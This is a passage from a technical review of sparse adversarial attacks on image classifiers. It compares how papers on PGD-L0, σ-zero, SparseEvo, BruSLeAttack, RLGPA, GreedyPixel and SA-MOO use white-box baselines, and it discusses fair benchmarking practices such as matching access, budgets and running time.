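| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 100.0% | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| σ-zero | 100.0% | 95.3% | 73.0% |

PGD-L0 was the weakest attack on all three models, by up to 36.8 points, but it isn't always last. With 100 colour values, it beat Sparse-RS on the L1-trained model, 67.5% to 63.3%, and on one MNIST model it came within 0.1 points of σ-zero at 50 values.

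The ranking of the stronger attacks depends on how long they run. With a limit of 24 colour values on the L∞-trained model, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 77.1% to 72.5%. When both had five times as much computation, Sparse-RS led by 82.9% to 80.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that Sparse-RS isn't a direct competitor because it has no access to gradients.

They also compared σ-zero with older attacks that minimise the change. The closest in performance was the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already mislabels. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, with 1,000 steps each, σ-zero had to change a median of 5 colour values and took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 7 colour values and 232 seconds for Brendel and Bethge. But with only 100 steps, Brendel and Bethge found smaller changes on several CIFAR-10 models, including the L1-trained one, where its median was 37 colour values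 and σ-zero's was 43.

σ-zero's strong results here seem to conflict with the GRS tests, where it left far more images unbroken than Sparse-AutoAttack. The unit of the limit probably explains part of this. The GRS tests count pixels, while σ-zero as published pays the same penalty for a second colour value in one pixel as for a first colour value in another. It has no reason to concentrate its changes in few pixels unless someone adapts the penalty. Sparse-AutoAttack also combines three long runs. A good result with one unit therefore doesn't guarantee a strong reference with the other.

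### From 39.3% to 87.0%

PGD-L0's published results vary widely. In Croce and Hein's 2019 test on ImageNet photographs, it had a success rate of 39.3% with 100 pixels. In the 2022 tests by Croce and colleagues, it produced a robust error of 87.0% with only 50 pixels.

The metric explains little of the gap, because the 2019 result is still only 46% when converted to robust error. Sampling error doesn't explain the remaining 41 points, because the 95% margin on the 89 attacked images is only about 10 points each way.

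The networks also differed, with the 87.0% measured on VGG-16-BN and the 39.3% on a ResNet-50. But even on a ResNet-50, the 2022 success rate was about 76%, almost twice the 2019 rate, with half as many pixels.

The difference in classes probably matters more. The 2019 model sorted photographs into nine broad categories, while the 2022 models used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 1,000 classes, the attacker has many more similar wrong classes to choose from. For example, changing the prediction from one dog breed to another counts as a success, but it wouldn't if all dogs shared a category.

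Tuning could matter just as much. The 2022 test ran PGD-L0 for 2,000 steps with a step size chosen for the task. If the 2019 ImageNet test used the same settings as the main 2019 test, each restart had only 20 steps to find up to 100 pixels to change. No published test varies these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains.

Later work doesn't fill this gap for ImageNet. Zhong and Liu omitted PGD-L0 from their tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet because it performed poorly, and Cinà and colleagues omitted it from their ImageNet tests because it took too much computation. Most of the evidence that PGD-L0 is weaker than newer gradient attacks therefore comes from images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller.

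Some papers also use PGD-L0 as a transfer attack. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists it as one and describes such gradient methods as strong on the source model but limited on unseen ones. Zhong and Liu measured this drop in success for Sparse-PGD with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. The projected version succeeded on 58.0% of images against the VGG-11 network used to create them, and on 43.9% when the same images were given to a ResNet-18. A PGD-L0 result from a transfer test therefore can't serve as a reference for what an attacker with the target's weights could do.

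PGD-L0 may be a good reference in one paper and a poor one in another, even when both use the same dataset and pixel limit. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 model against PGD-L0 in 2019, and with 10 pixels its accuracy was only 9 points higher under PGD-L0 than under CornerSearch. Zhong and Liu repeated the training with the same settings on a different network. Their model's accuracy was 66.1% under PGD-L0, 20.7% under CornerSearch and 15.1% under Sparse-AutoAttack, so PGD-L0 overstated its robustness by at least 51 points.

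## How sparse-attack papers present the white-box comparison

PGD-L0 can be a strong baseline on one model and a weak one on another, so a reader needs to know how the experimenters ran it and what they conclude from it. Some sparse-attack papers present PGD-L0 as an ideal that a black-box attack should approach, while others report its results but leave it out of the ranking.

### PGD-L0 as an ideal

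When Vo and colleagues introduced SparseEvo in 2022, they called PGD-L0 "an ideal case baseline" for the success a black-box attack could achieve. They chose it because it had outperformed other white-box attacks, although SparseFool had beaten it in Croce and Hein's 2019 test on ImageNet.

SparseEvo is an evolutionary algorithm, which means that it keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to get better ones. A candidate is a list $v$ with a 1 for every changed pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. Changed pixels take their colours from a starting image $x'$ that the model already labels as the attacker wants, so pixel $i$ of the submitted image is

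$$\tilde x_i=(1-v_i)\,x_i+v_i\,x'_i.$$

The attack keeps ten candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Take the candidate closest to the original image and choose two others at random.
2. Mix the two random candidates by copying each entry from one or the other with equal probability.
3. Restore every pixel of the closest candidate that the mixture leaves unchanged, and then a small random share of the remaining changes (0.1% in targeted ImageNet attacks).
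4. Submit the new image. If it has the right label and is closer to the original than the worst candidate, put it in that candidate's place.

A new candidate contains only changes that the closest candidate already had, so the search can remove changes but cannot restore them or adjust colours. PGD-L0 can restore changes and adjust colours, and it also has access to the gradient.

The ImageNet tests used 200 images that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, with five target classes per image in the targeted tests. PGD-L0 had no query limit, and its success rates combine the best results from several pixel budgets. Vo and colleagues concluded that SparseEvo matched PGD-L0's success rate with 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks and performed comparably with about 20,000 in targeted ones. The table converts their median sparsities to pixels.

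| Dataset and goal | Queries for SparseEvo | Median pixels, PGD-L0 | Median pixels, SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 25 | 40 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 306 | 381 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 72 | 26 |

The success rates reported with these medians are all 99% or higher, so they differ by at most one percentage point in each row. Any two attacks will have similar success rates if the sparsity limit is loose enough for both to succeed almost every time.

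In a test on 100 images, untargeted PGD-L0 reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 5% at a sparsity of 0.002, or about 100 pixels, while SparseEvo reduced it to 17% with 5,000 queries. At a sparsity of 0.004, both reduced it to zero. The claim that SparseEvo matches PGD-L0 with 5,000 queries therefore holds only at the looser of these two limits.

The claim about targeted attacks is better supported, but only at loose sparsity limits. At a sparsity of 0.02, or about 1,000 pixels, PGD-L0 reduced accuracy to 2.0%, and SparseEvo reduced it to 2.2% with 20,000 queries. With 10,000 queries, SparseEvo left accuracy at 66.8%, so the claim depends on the query budget.

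SparseEvo, which uses only the model's predicted labels, sometimes beat PGD-L0, the supposedly ideal white-box attack. At a sparsity of 0.004, untargeted PGD-L0 reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to 14%, while SparseEvo reduced it to 7%. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD-L0 needed almost three times as many pixels as SparseEvo.

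In an appendix, Vo and colleagues point out that each projection may give PGD-L0 an image that is a poor starting point for the next step. PGD-L0 may therefore find only an approximate solution, even with full access to the model. They conclude that it "may not always be an upper bound for the attack performance", particularly in untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

This is correct, and it leaves "ideal" with little meaning. The word still appears in the main text's discussion of the results, although the conclusion directs readers to the appendix. In the abstract, Vo and colleagues describe SparseEvo as competitive with "the state-of-the-art gradient-based whitebox attacks", but they tested only one white-box attack, PGD-L0.

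Calling PGD-L0 "ideal" is most misleading for models trained to resist attacks. Vo and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against small changes to every pixel and found that SparseEvo was comparable to the "ideal" PGD-L0 after only 500 queries. On a similar model, Zhong and Liu found that PGD-L0 failed on three times as many images as an ensemble of stronger attacks did. A black-box attack that matches PGD-L0 on such a model may still be far weaker than the best white-box attack.

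### The same baseline in two laboratories

Zhou and colleagues later ran PGD-L0 and SparseEvo for their RLGPA paper, using the same network architectures and query budgets. Their medians, again converted to pixels, are often very different.

| Dataset and goal | PGD-L0, 2022 paper | PGD-L0, RLGPA paper | SparseEvo, 2022 paper | SparseEvo, RLGPA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 25 | 25 | 40 | 115 |
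| ImageNet, targeted | 306 | 186 | 381 | 351 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 6 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 72 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

In the last row, PGD-L0 improved from 72 pixels to 16. SparseEvo needed about a third as many pixels as PGD-L0 in the 2022 paper, but slightly more than PGD-L0 in the RLGPA paper. Read alone, the two papers would lead to opposite conclusions about whether a label-only attack can beat a white-box attack on CIFAR-10.

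The two teams used different test images and perhaps different weights, so the comparison isn't controlled. But easier images should have helped both attacks, and SparseEvo improved much less than PGD-L0 did. PGD-L0's improvement more likely comes from how each team ran it, including the step size, number of iterations and pixel budgets.

The untargeted rows show the opposite problem. PGD-L0's results hardly changed, but SparseEvo needed about three times as many pixels on ImageNet and four times as many on CIFAR-10 in Zhou and colleagues' tests as in its published results. This makes RLGPA's lead over SparseEvo larger than it would be against the published results. RLGPA's untargeted medians, 0.0004 on ImageNet and 0.0026 on CIFAR-10, are still about half of SparseEvo's published medians.

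### A white-box result "for interest"

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) gave PGD-L0 a smaller role in *BRUSLEATTACK* than in their previous paper, on SparseEvo. They introduced a score-based attack and compared it mainly with Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues. They included a white-box sparse attack "for interest", and say in an appendix that it helps put the black-box results into context.

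BruSLeAttack works within a fixed pixel budget, like PGD-L0. It first creates a random image in which every colour value is either 0 or 1, and then searches for a set of pixels to copy from the random image into the original. The colours are fixed from the start, so the attack only has to choose positions. It learns from its own history as follows:

1. Copy a random set of pixels and record the loss, which is lower when the image is closer to fooling the model.
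2. Keep most of the copied pixels and replace the others, using a probability distribution over positions to decide which ones to keep and which to add.
3. When choosing new positions, favour those where the random image differs most from the original, because these changes are larger.
4. Submit the new image, and keep it only if the loss has fallen.
5. Update the distribution, so that pixels whose removal tends to raise the loss are more likely to stay.

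Sparse-RS also swaps pixels and keeps improvements, but it doesn't record which pixels mattered. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 82.7% of attempts at a sparsity of 0.004, compared with 79.1% for Sparse-RS. At 0.01, the success rates were 97.7% and 94.3%.

PGD-L0 appears in a separate plot of success against sparsity for targeted attacks on the same network. Vo and colleagues report that BruSLeAttack significantly outperformed PGD-L0 with 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with 500 queries, BruSLeAttack was significantly better at strict sparsity limits and comparable at looser ones.

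The SparseEvo paper describes an ImageNet test that matches this one, so its results suggest the size of the gap. About half of PGD-L0's attacks there needed more than 0.61% of the pixels (a median of 0.0061), while BruSLeAttack had a 93.0% success rate at a limit of 0.6%. Zhou and colleagues obtained better results from PGD-L0, with 73.5% success at 0.5%, but BruSLeAttack reached 82.7% at the stricter limit of 0.4%.

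Vo and colleagues call the result surprising but understandable. They argue that PGD-L0's projection has to find the smallest set of pixels that keeps the image adversarial, an NP-hard problem without an effective solution. But the projection uses a number of pixels fixed in advance, doesn't depend on the label and has an exact solution. The NP-hard problem is finding the smallest change that fools the model, and black-box attackers face it too.

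They also argue, more convincingly, that the set of sparse images is discrete, which makes it unsuitable for continuous optimisation. PGD-L0 can get stuck even when it solves every projection exactly. Croce and colleagues had made a similar point about Sparse-RS, writing that sparse constraints are "not easily handled even by gradient-based white-box attacks".

In the appendix, Vo and colleagues also adapt HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that normally changes every pixel, by adding a step meant to keep as few changes as possible. After 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the adapted attack still changed more than 90% of the pixels on average. A white-box attack adapted in a similar way, such as PGD-L0, does far better, but neither adaptation shows what an attack designed for sparse changes could achieve with the same access.

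The abstract and conclusion of the BruSLeAttack paper compare BruSLeAttack with the best earlier score-based attack and don't mention its win over PGD-L0. The omission is appropriate for a result included for interest, since outperforming PGD-L0 is little evidence of whether BruSLeAttack is the best choice for an attacker who sees scores.

### A reference outside the ranking

Zhou and colleagues give the most explicit rules for their white-box results. They compare RLGPA numerically with Pointwise and SparseEvo, because all three receive only the top label and try to change as little of the image as possible. They use PGD-L0 and σ-zero (the gradient attack that replaces the count of changed colour values with a smooth function) only as references for success at a given sparsity. They leave both out of query rankings, because gradient steps are not queries to the attacked model.

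RLGPA restores colour values in groups, each containing by default 0.2% of the values that still differ from the original. With 100,000 changed values left, the attack tries to restore 200 at a time, and with 500 left, one at a time.

A small neural network chooses how to form and order the groups. It picks one of seven actions, each of which combines a group size with one of these ordering rules:

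- start with the colour values that differ least from the original;
- form random groups and start with those that differ most;
- start with values whose restoration has worked before on the same image.

The network then receives a reward that depends mainly on how many values the attack restored relative to the number of queries it used. The network keeps learning from one image to the next.

RLGPA uses at most 20,000 queries on an ImageNet image, but this limit doesn't count the queries on earlier images that it also learned from. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test with 2,000 queries per image, RLGPA succeeded on 59% of images at a sparsity of 0.01. When Zhou and colleagues reset the network before every image, its success rate fell to 21%. PGD-L0 doesn't learn from earlier images.

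An attacker with a single image could avoid most of this loss by not using the network. A fixed version that always used the third ordering rule succeeded on 57% of images, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the full attack. The extra queries therefore probably explain little of how RLGPA compares with PGD-L0, although they tested this only on CIFAR-10.

They also leave score-based attacks out of the numerical comparison, arguing that a query that returns scores reveals much more than one that returns a label, so counting each as one query would be unfair. This is a good reason to exclude BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS from a plot of sparsity against queries, but not from a plot of success against sparsity that includes PGD-L0 and σ-zero, since those attacks have access to even more information.

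Comparing RLGPA with the published BruSLeAttack results suggests that seeing only labels is a large handicap in targeted attacks and a rather small one in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack succeeded 82.7% of the time at a sparsity of 0.004 with 10,000 queries. RLGPA, with a looser limit of 0.005, succeeded 27.0% of the time with the same number of queries and 75.5% with twice as many. In untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded 90.8% of the time at 0.0008 and RLGPA 89.0% at 0.001. These comparisons are inexact because the tests used different images, and BruSLeAttack counts pixels while RLGPA counts colour values. Comparing RLGPA only with white-box and label-only attacks does not show how the handicap differs between targeted and untargeted attacks.

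Zhou and colleagues state that the white-box references appear only in the view of success against sparsity, but they also print PGD-L0 and σ-zero in both main results tables, one of which gives median sparsities. They helpfully explain in that table's caption that the white-box rows are for reference only and have no part in the query comparison, but the rows share columns with RLGPA's, so readers will compare them. The description of the experiments gives RLGPA's learning rate, batch size and exploration schedule, but not PGD-L0's step size, restarts or pixel budgets.

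### Seven wins out of eight

One of these tables is detailed enough to check how RLGPA compares with the white-box attacks. It covers ResNet-50 and ViT, with 200 ImageNet images each for untargeted and targeted attacks. The first three numerical columns below give success rates at RLGPA's full budget of 5,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The last column gives RLGPA's lead over PGD-L0 in percentage points, with an approximate 95% margin of error.

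| Goal, model and sparsity limit | σ-zero | PGD-L0 | RLGPA | Lead over PGD-L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50, 0.001 | 100% | 74.0% | 89.0% | 15.0 ± 7.5 |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50, 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | −0.5 ± 1.0 |
| Untargeted, ViT, 0.001 | 100% | 46.5% | 63.0% | 16.5 ± 9.6 |
| Untargeted, ViT, 0.005 | 100% | 91.5% | 98.0% | 6.5 ± 4.3 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50, 0.001 | 60.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 2.5 ± 2.9 |
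| Targeted, ResNet-50, 0.005 | 100% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 2.0 ± 8.5 |
| Targeted, ViT, 0.001 | 57.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.0 ± 3.1 |
| Targeted, ViT, 0.005 | 98.0% | 41.5% | 73.0% | 31.5 ± 9.2 |

RLGPA, a label-only attack, has a higher success rate than PGD-L0 in seven of the eight rows, but it never beats σ-zero. A comparison with PGD-L0 alone would therefore suggest that it had overtaken white-box attacks, while one with σ-zero alone would suggest that it was far behind, by 24.5 to 57 points in the targeted tests.

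The margins come from the usual formula for two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ measured on $n$ images each:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With $n=200$, four of RLGPA's seven leads exceed their margins of error. The other three are within theirs and amount to four or five images each. For example, 75.5% and 73.5% are 151 and 147 images, and each success rate has a margin of error of about six points.

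The formula treats the two sets of images as independent samples. If both attacks ran on the same 200 images, a paired test would be more precise, because it looks only at images on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. The success rates alone don't reveal how many such images there were. But suppose that RLGPA succeeded on every image that PGD-L0 did and on four more, which is the most favourable possibility. If the attacks were equally strong, each of those four images would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of all four favouring the same attack would be

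$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125.$$

The p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the two-point lead isn't good evidence that RLGPA is stronger than PGD-L0 in that test.

Three of the four clear leads are on the ViT, where PGD-L0 does poorly. In the targeted test at the 0.005 limit, PGD-L0 succeeded on 41.5% of images and σ-zero on 98.0%, so almost all of these images had an adversarial example within the limit. Vo and colleagues also found that SparseEvo compared best with PGD-L0 on a ViT. RLGPA's biggest lead is probably due as much to PGD-L0's weakness on this architecture as to RLGPA's strength.

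How often RLGPA beats PGD-L0 also depends on the query budget. With smaller budgets of 2,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 10,000 for targeted ones, RLGPA beats PGD-L0 in four of the eight rows. Its success rate in the targeted ResNet-50 test at 0.005 falls from 75.5% to 27.0%, compared with 73.5% for PGD-L0. Any claim that RLGPA matches PGD-L0 should specify 20,000 queries, even though PGD-L0 makes none.

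The unit of sparsity also favours RLGPA, which can spread its changed colour values over more pixels than PGD-L0 is allowed to change at the same limit. In the targeted setting, RLGPA has the lower median sparsity by the paper's definition, at 0.0034 compared with 0.0037 for PGD-L0. But PGD-L0's median is about 186 pixels, while RLGPA's could be as many as 512.

σ-zero also changes individual colour values, so its unit matches RLGPA's better. The table shows the median sparsities on the ResNet networks at RLGPA's full budget.

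| Dataset and goal | σ-zero | PGD-L0 | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.0009 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.0013 | 0.0068 | 0.0026 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.0036 | 0.0156 | 0.0085 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet results that RLGPA reaches sparsity levels "comparable to the white-box methods" σ-zero and PGD-L0. This is fair for PGD-L0, apart from the question of units, but not for σ-zero. In the targeted ImageNet test, σ-zero needed to change about a quarter as many values as RLGPA, roughly 135 compared with 512. On CIFAR-10, it needed to change about half as many.

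Zhou and colleagues took the published σ-zero attack to be untargeted, so they wrote their own extension to produce the targeted results. They state that these are not official σ-zero results. This makes the numbers a less reliable guide to how good σ-zero is, but it doesn't weaken the case against "comparable", because every success is an image that fools the model within the limit. If the extension is imperfect, a better version would put RLGPA further behind.

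In their conclusion, Zhou and colleagues claim that RLGPA improves only on Pointwise and SparseEvo, which have the same access as RLGPA. Their protocol was designed to test this claim. They could make their sentence about white-box methods accurate by saying that RLGPA reached a sparsity similar to PGD-L0's on ImageNet with up to 20,000 queries, and that σ-zero needed far fewer changes.

### One perturbation limit for both kinds of attack

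*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison by giving white-box and black-box attacks the same limit of 4/255 on the change to each colour value. The white-box references were APGD, an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size, and AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes APGD. PGD-L0 would not have been a suitable reference because the limit restricts the size of each change, not the number of changed pixels.

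GreedyPixel uses a substitute model to rank the image's pixels by the size of their gradients, then goes through them one at a time. For each pixel, it tries all eight ways of raising or lowering red, green and blue by the full 4/255 and submits each version to the target, which takes eight queries. It keeps the best version if it lowers the correct class's lead, and otherwise leaves the pixel alone. The white-box version ranks the pixels by the target model's own gradients instead.

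The table gives success rates on 1,000 images from each dataset. The target was a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Attack | Queries allowed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, white-box | unlimited | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack, white-box | unlimited | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | unlimited | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | 20,000 | 100.0% | 60.0% |

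Wang and colleagues describe GreedyPixel as bridging the gap between black-box practicality and white-box performance. The CIFAR-10 result supports this, but all the attacks in the table reached 100%, so the test was too easy to separate them. On ImageNet, a gap of 40 points remains, which readers can see in the results because the attacks had the same goal, model and permitted changes.

The two versions of GreedyPixel differ in both their query limits and their access to the model, so the gap between their results doesn't measure only the value of having the weights. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the query limit. On a 224 × 224 image, a full pass over the pixels takes 401,408 queries, so an attack with 20,000 queries can try only 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image. On CIFAR-10, a full pass takes 8,192 queries. Testing the white-box version with 20,000 queries would show how much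 of the gap comes from its better pixel ranking.

The claim of "white-box-level precision" also relies on measures of visual similarity, on which GreedyPixel does better than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is designed only to fool the model within the limit, with no incentive to leave pixels unchanged. GreedyPixel stops as soon as it succeeds, often after changing a small part of the image. A white-box attack that minimises visible changes would be a better reference for this claim.

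GreedyPixel's comparison with BruSLeAttack is less well matched. Wang and colleagues removed the 4/255 limit and reported success rates of 99.9% for GreedyPixel and 98.0% for BruSLeAttack on the ResNet-50. BruSLeAttack could change 50 pixels, while GreedyPixel had no fixed pixel limit and used 980 queries on average, enough to try about 122 pixels. The extra pixels could easily explain the 1.9-point lead.

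### White-box attacks as direct rivals

In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), Williams and Li report that their score-based attack, SA-MOO, outperforms state-of-the-art white-box sparse attacks in both success rate and number of changed pixels. They compare it with the white-box attacks GreedyFool, SAPF and Homotopy. They mention PGD-L0 in their review of earlier work but don't include it in the comparison.

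SA-MOO tries to fool the model while keeping the total size of the change small. It keeps a population of candidate changes, exchanges pixels between them, and introduces new random pixels. To rank two candidates, it applies these rules:

- a candidate that fools the model beats one that doesn't;
- if both fool the model, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins;
- if neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

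The perturbation adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour value before clipping, so the value either stays the same or ends up at one of the two extremes. GreedyFool and the Homotopy attack normally limit how far a colour value can move. Williams and Li removed that limit "to provide a fair comparison" and left SAPF unchanged because it has no such limit.

Removing the limit makes the permitted changes more alike. The white-box attacks can then choose any valid colour, while SA-MOO can use only the extremes or the original, so SA-MOO has no advantage in the size of its colour changes. But the two altered attacks then run outside the setting they were designed for. A white-box attack designed for small colour changes may not use large ones well without retuning.

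Williams and Li also say that the earlier white-box sparse attacks assume access to many queries, and that this limits their use when queries are scarce. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, hold that gradient steps shouldn't count as queries at all. The difference matters for SA-MOO because efficiency is central to its claims. Its budget is 1,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

A black-box attack can beat particular white-box attacks, as Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack beat PGD-L0. Such a win shows that the white-box attacks searched badly in that test, because an attacker with the weights could also have run the black-box attack. The claim that SA-MOO outperforms "white-box sparse attacks" is therefore best read as a claim about GreedyFool, SAPF and the Homotopy attack with the settings that Williams and Li used.

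### The practices side by side

These five papers all include a white-box comparison, and they overlap in authors and baselines. They show that practices differ widely, but estimating how common each practice is would take a systematic survey of a much larger set of papers.

| Paper and attack | White-box attacks | Role | Budgets | Where the comparison appears | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
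| Vo and colleagues, SparseEvo | PGD-L0 | "Ideal case baseline" | No query limit for PGD-L0, best result over several pixel budgets; up to 20,000 queries for SparseEvo | Abstract, main plots and appendix tables | Comparable success with limited queries; the appendix adds that PGD-L0 may not be an upper bound |
| Vo and colleagues, BruSLeAttack | PGD-L0 | Included "for interest" and context | 10,000 queries for BruSLeAttack on ImageNet, 500 on CIFAR-10 | A plot in the main text and another in the appendix | BruSLeAttack is stronger, except at loose limits on CIFAR-10 |
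| Zhou and colleagues, RLGPA | PGD-L0 and σ-zero | Reference for success at a given sparsity, outside query rankings | White-box attacks run until they converge; up to 20,000 queries for RLGPA | Plots of success against sparsity and both main results tables | Sparsity "comparable" to both, which holds for PGD-L0 but not for σ-zero |
| Wang and colleagues, GreedyPixel | APGD and AutoAttack | Benchmark under the same limit of 4/255 | Unlimited for white-box attacks; 20,000 queries for black-box attacks | Main results tables, grouped by threat model | Close to white-box performance, which holds on CIFAR-10 but not for the ImageNet ResNet-50 |
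| Williams and Li, SA-MOO | GreedyFool, SAPF and Homotopy | Direct rivals | 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet; colour limits removed from GreedyFool and Homotopy | Abstract and main comparison | SA-MOO outperforms white-box sparse attacks |

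## Guidelines and benchmarks for comparing attacks

The papers above differ in how they treat white-box results, partly because experimenters may use these results to rank attacks or to find out how robust a model is.

Researchers who want to rank attacks have to match their access to the model, goal, permitted changes and computation, since otherwise an attack may win because it had better conditions. To estimate robustness, researchers should run every attack that the threat model permits, however different the attacks are, and keep the most successful attack's result for each image.

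Suppose a label-only attack fools 60 of 100 images, a gradient attack fools 70, and at least one of the two fools 80. The model's robust accuracy is then at most 20%, because 80 images have a known adversarial example. But these numbers don't show which algorithm searches better, because the gradient attack had access to the model's weights.

### Sorting attacks by the attacker's resources

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by four properties:

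- whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt;
- whether the model returns only its top label, scores for a few classes, or scores for all classes;
- how closely the attacker's data resemble the model's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

These properties give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. They also count a ready-made public model as a resource, and classify attacks that use one by how closely its training data resemble the target model's.

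RLGPA and SparseEvo belong in the same category of this scheme because both receive labels and use no substitute model. GreedyPixel and BruSLeAttack belong in different categories because, although both are score-based, GreedyPixel also uses a substitute model to rank pixels. The term "score-based" is therefore not enough to describe an attack's access.

Mahmood and Rathbun use four simpler groups for the 20 attacks they survey: score-based, decision-based, transfer and "non-traditional". CornerSearch is in the last group because it limits the number of changed pixels. Readers can't tell from this grouping that it also needs class scores.

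They add a check on what each paper counts as a success, written as

$$W=[w_c,\,w_q,\,w_\epsilon].$$

Each entry is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions are that the model gives a wrong label (or the target label), that the attack stays within a query limit, and that the change stays within a size limit. By this classification, only two of the 20 papers enforce all three.

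Their example compares Square Attack with ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, on Inception v3. The comparison is invalid because Square Attack had to keep the L2 norm of its change below 5, while ZO-ADMM's successes had no size limit. ZO-ADMM's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it is the stronger attack. The text gives the rates as 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, although their own results table gives ZO-ADMM 98%.

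Two attacks with the same $W$ may still not be comparable. The entries record whether a limit exists, but not whether it is 50 pixels or 50 colour values, and they don't record whether the attack is targeted.

### Giving the older attack the same help

Giving attacks the same access can reverse a published ranking. The attack ODS-RGF estimates gradients from queries and uses four substitute models to choose promising directions. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no substitute models.

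Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first creates adversarial images for the substitutes and tries them on the target. It runs Square Attack only on the images for which this fails.

| Attack | Uses substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

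ODS-RGF roughly halves the queries of plain Square Attack, but Hybrid-Square needs less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. If the images that needed Square Attack took the usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% of the images must have fooled the target at the first attempt. Most of the reduction in queries therefore came from the substitute models, although the original comparison attributed it to the new algorithm.

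Another experiment shows that comparing attacks with the same access isn't enough if all of them are weak. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to the targeted setting where the attacker receives the top label and its score. Their version clearly beat NES, the only earlier attack designed for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than their version at most query budgets.

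An attacker who receives the score could also run SignFlip, which needs only the label. A fair baseline for a new attack is therefore the best attack that can run with the same information or less. The label-only attacks that Zhou and colleagues compare against already meet this condition. A new score-based attack would need to be compared with a strong label-only attack as well as other score-based ones.

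### Iterations, queries or time

Matching resource use is harder because attacks use different kinds of resources. Researchers often give transfer attacks the same number of iterations, but an iteration may take much longer in one attack than in another.

Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for the same time. With 100 images, a slight difference in success could easily be chance, but the difference in speed is large enough to matter.

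The usual 40 iterations were also too few. MIDI-FGSM succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after 40 iterations, but on nearly 80% with longer runs. The longer runs still took less time than 40 iterations of a slower attack, Admix-FGSM. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running attacks until their success rates level off, and comparing them by running time if resources are limited.

A transfer attacker can't always tell when more iterations have stopped helping. The transfer attacks fooled the substitute models on every image almost immediately, while their success on the target kept rising. Against one model trained to resist attacks, success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, although the loss on the substitutes kept improving. An experimenter who reports the best iteration uses knowledge that a real attacker wouldn't have.

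Running time can also change the ranking of query attacks. BayesOpt and RayS are both label-only attacks, and BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the answers to earlier ones. BayesOpt beat RayS when both had few queries, but RayS had a much higher success rate after the same local running time. An attacker who pays for each query might choose BayesOpt, while one who can run a sealed copy of the model on their own hardware might choose RayS. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting both the number of queries and the running time for query attacks.

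They also recommend hard tests, such as targeted attacks, small limits and models trained to resist attacks. In one of their untargeted tests, Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images with a single query, so those images are no use for comparing how well attacks search.

### How AttackBench ranks gradient attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for gradient-based white-box attacks, counts model passes instead of time. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, which allows 1,000 steps if each step uses one forward and one backward pass.

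The benchmark counts passes with a wrapper around the model, so the count includes restarts and internal parameter searches. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, which stops further progress without crashing the program. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial change found so far, because some programs return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

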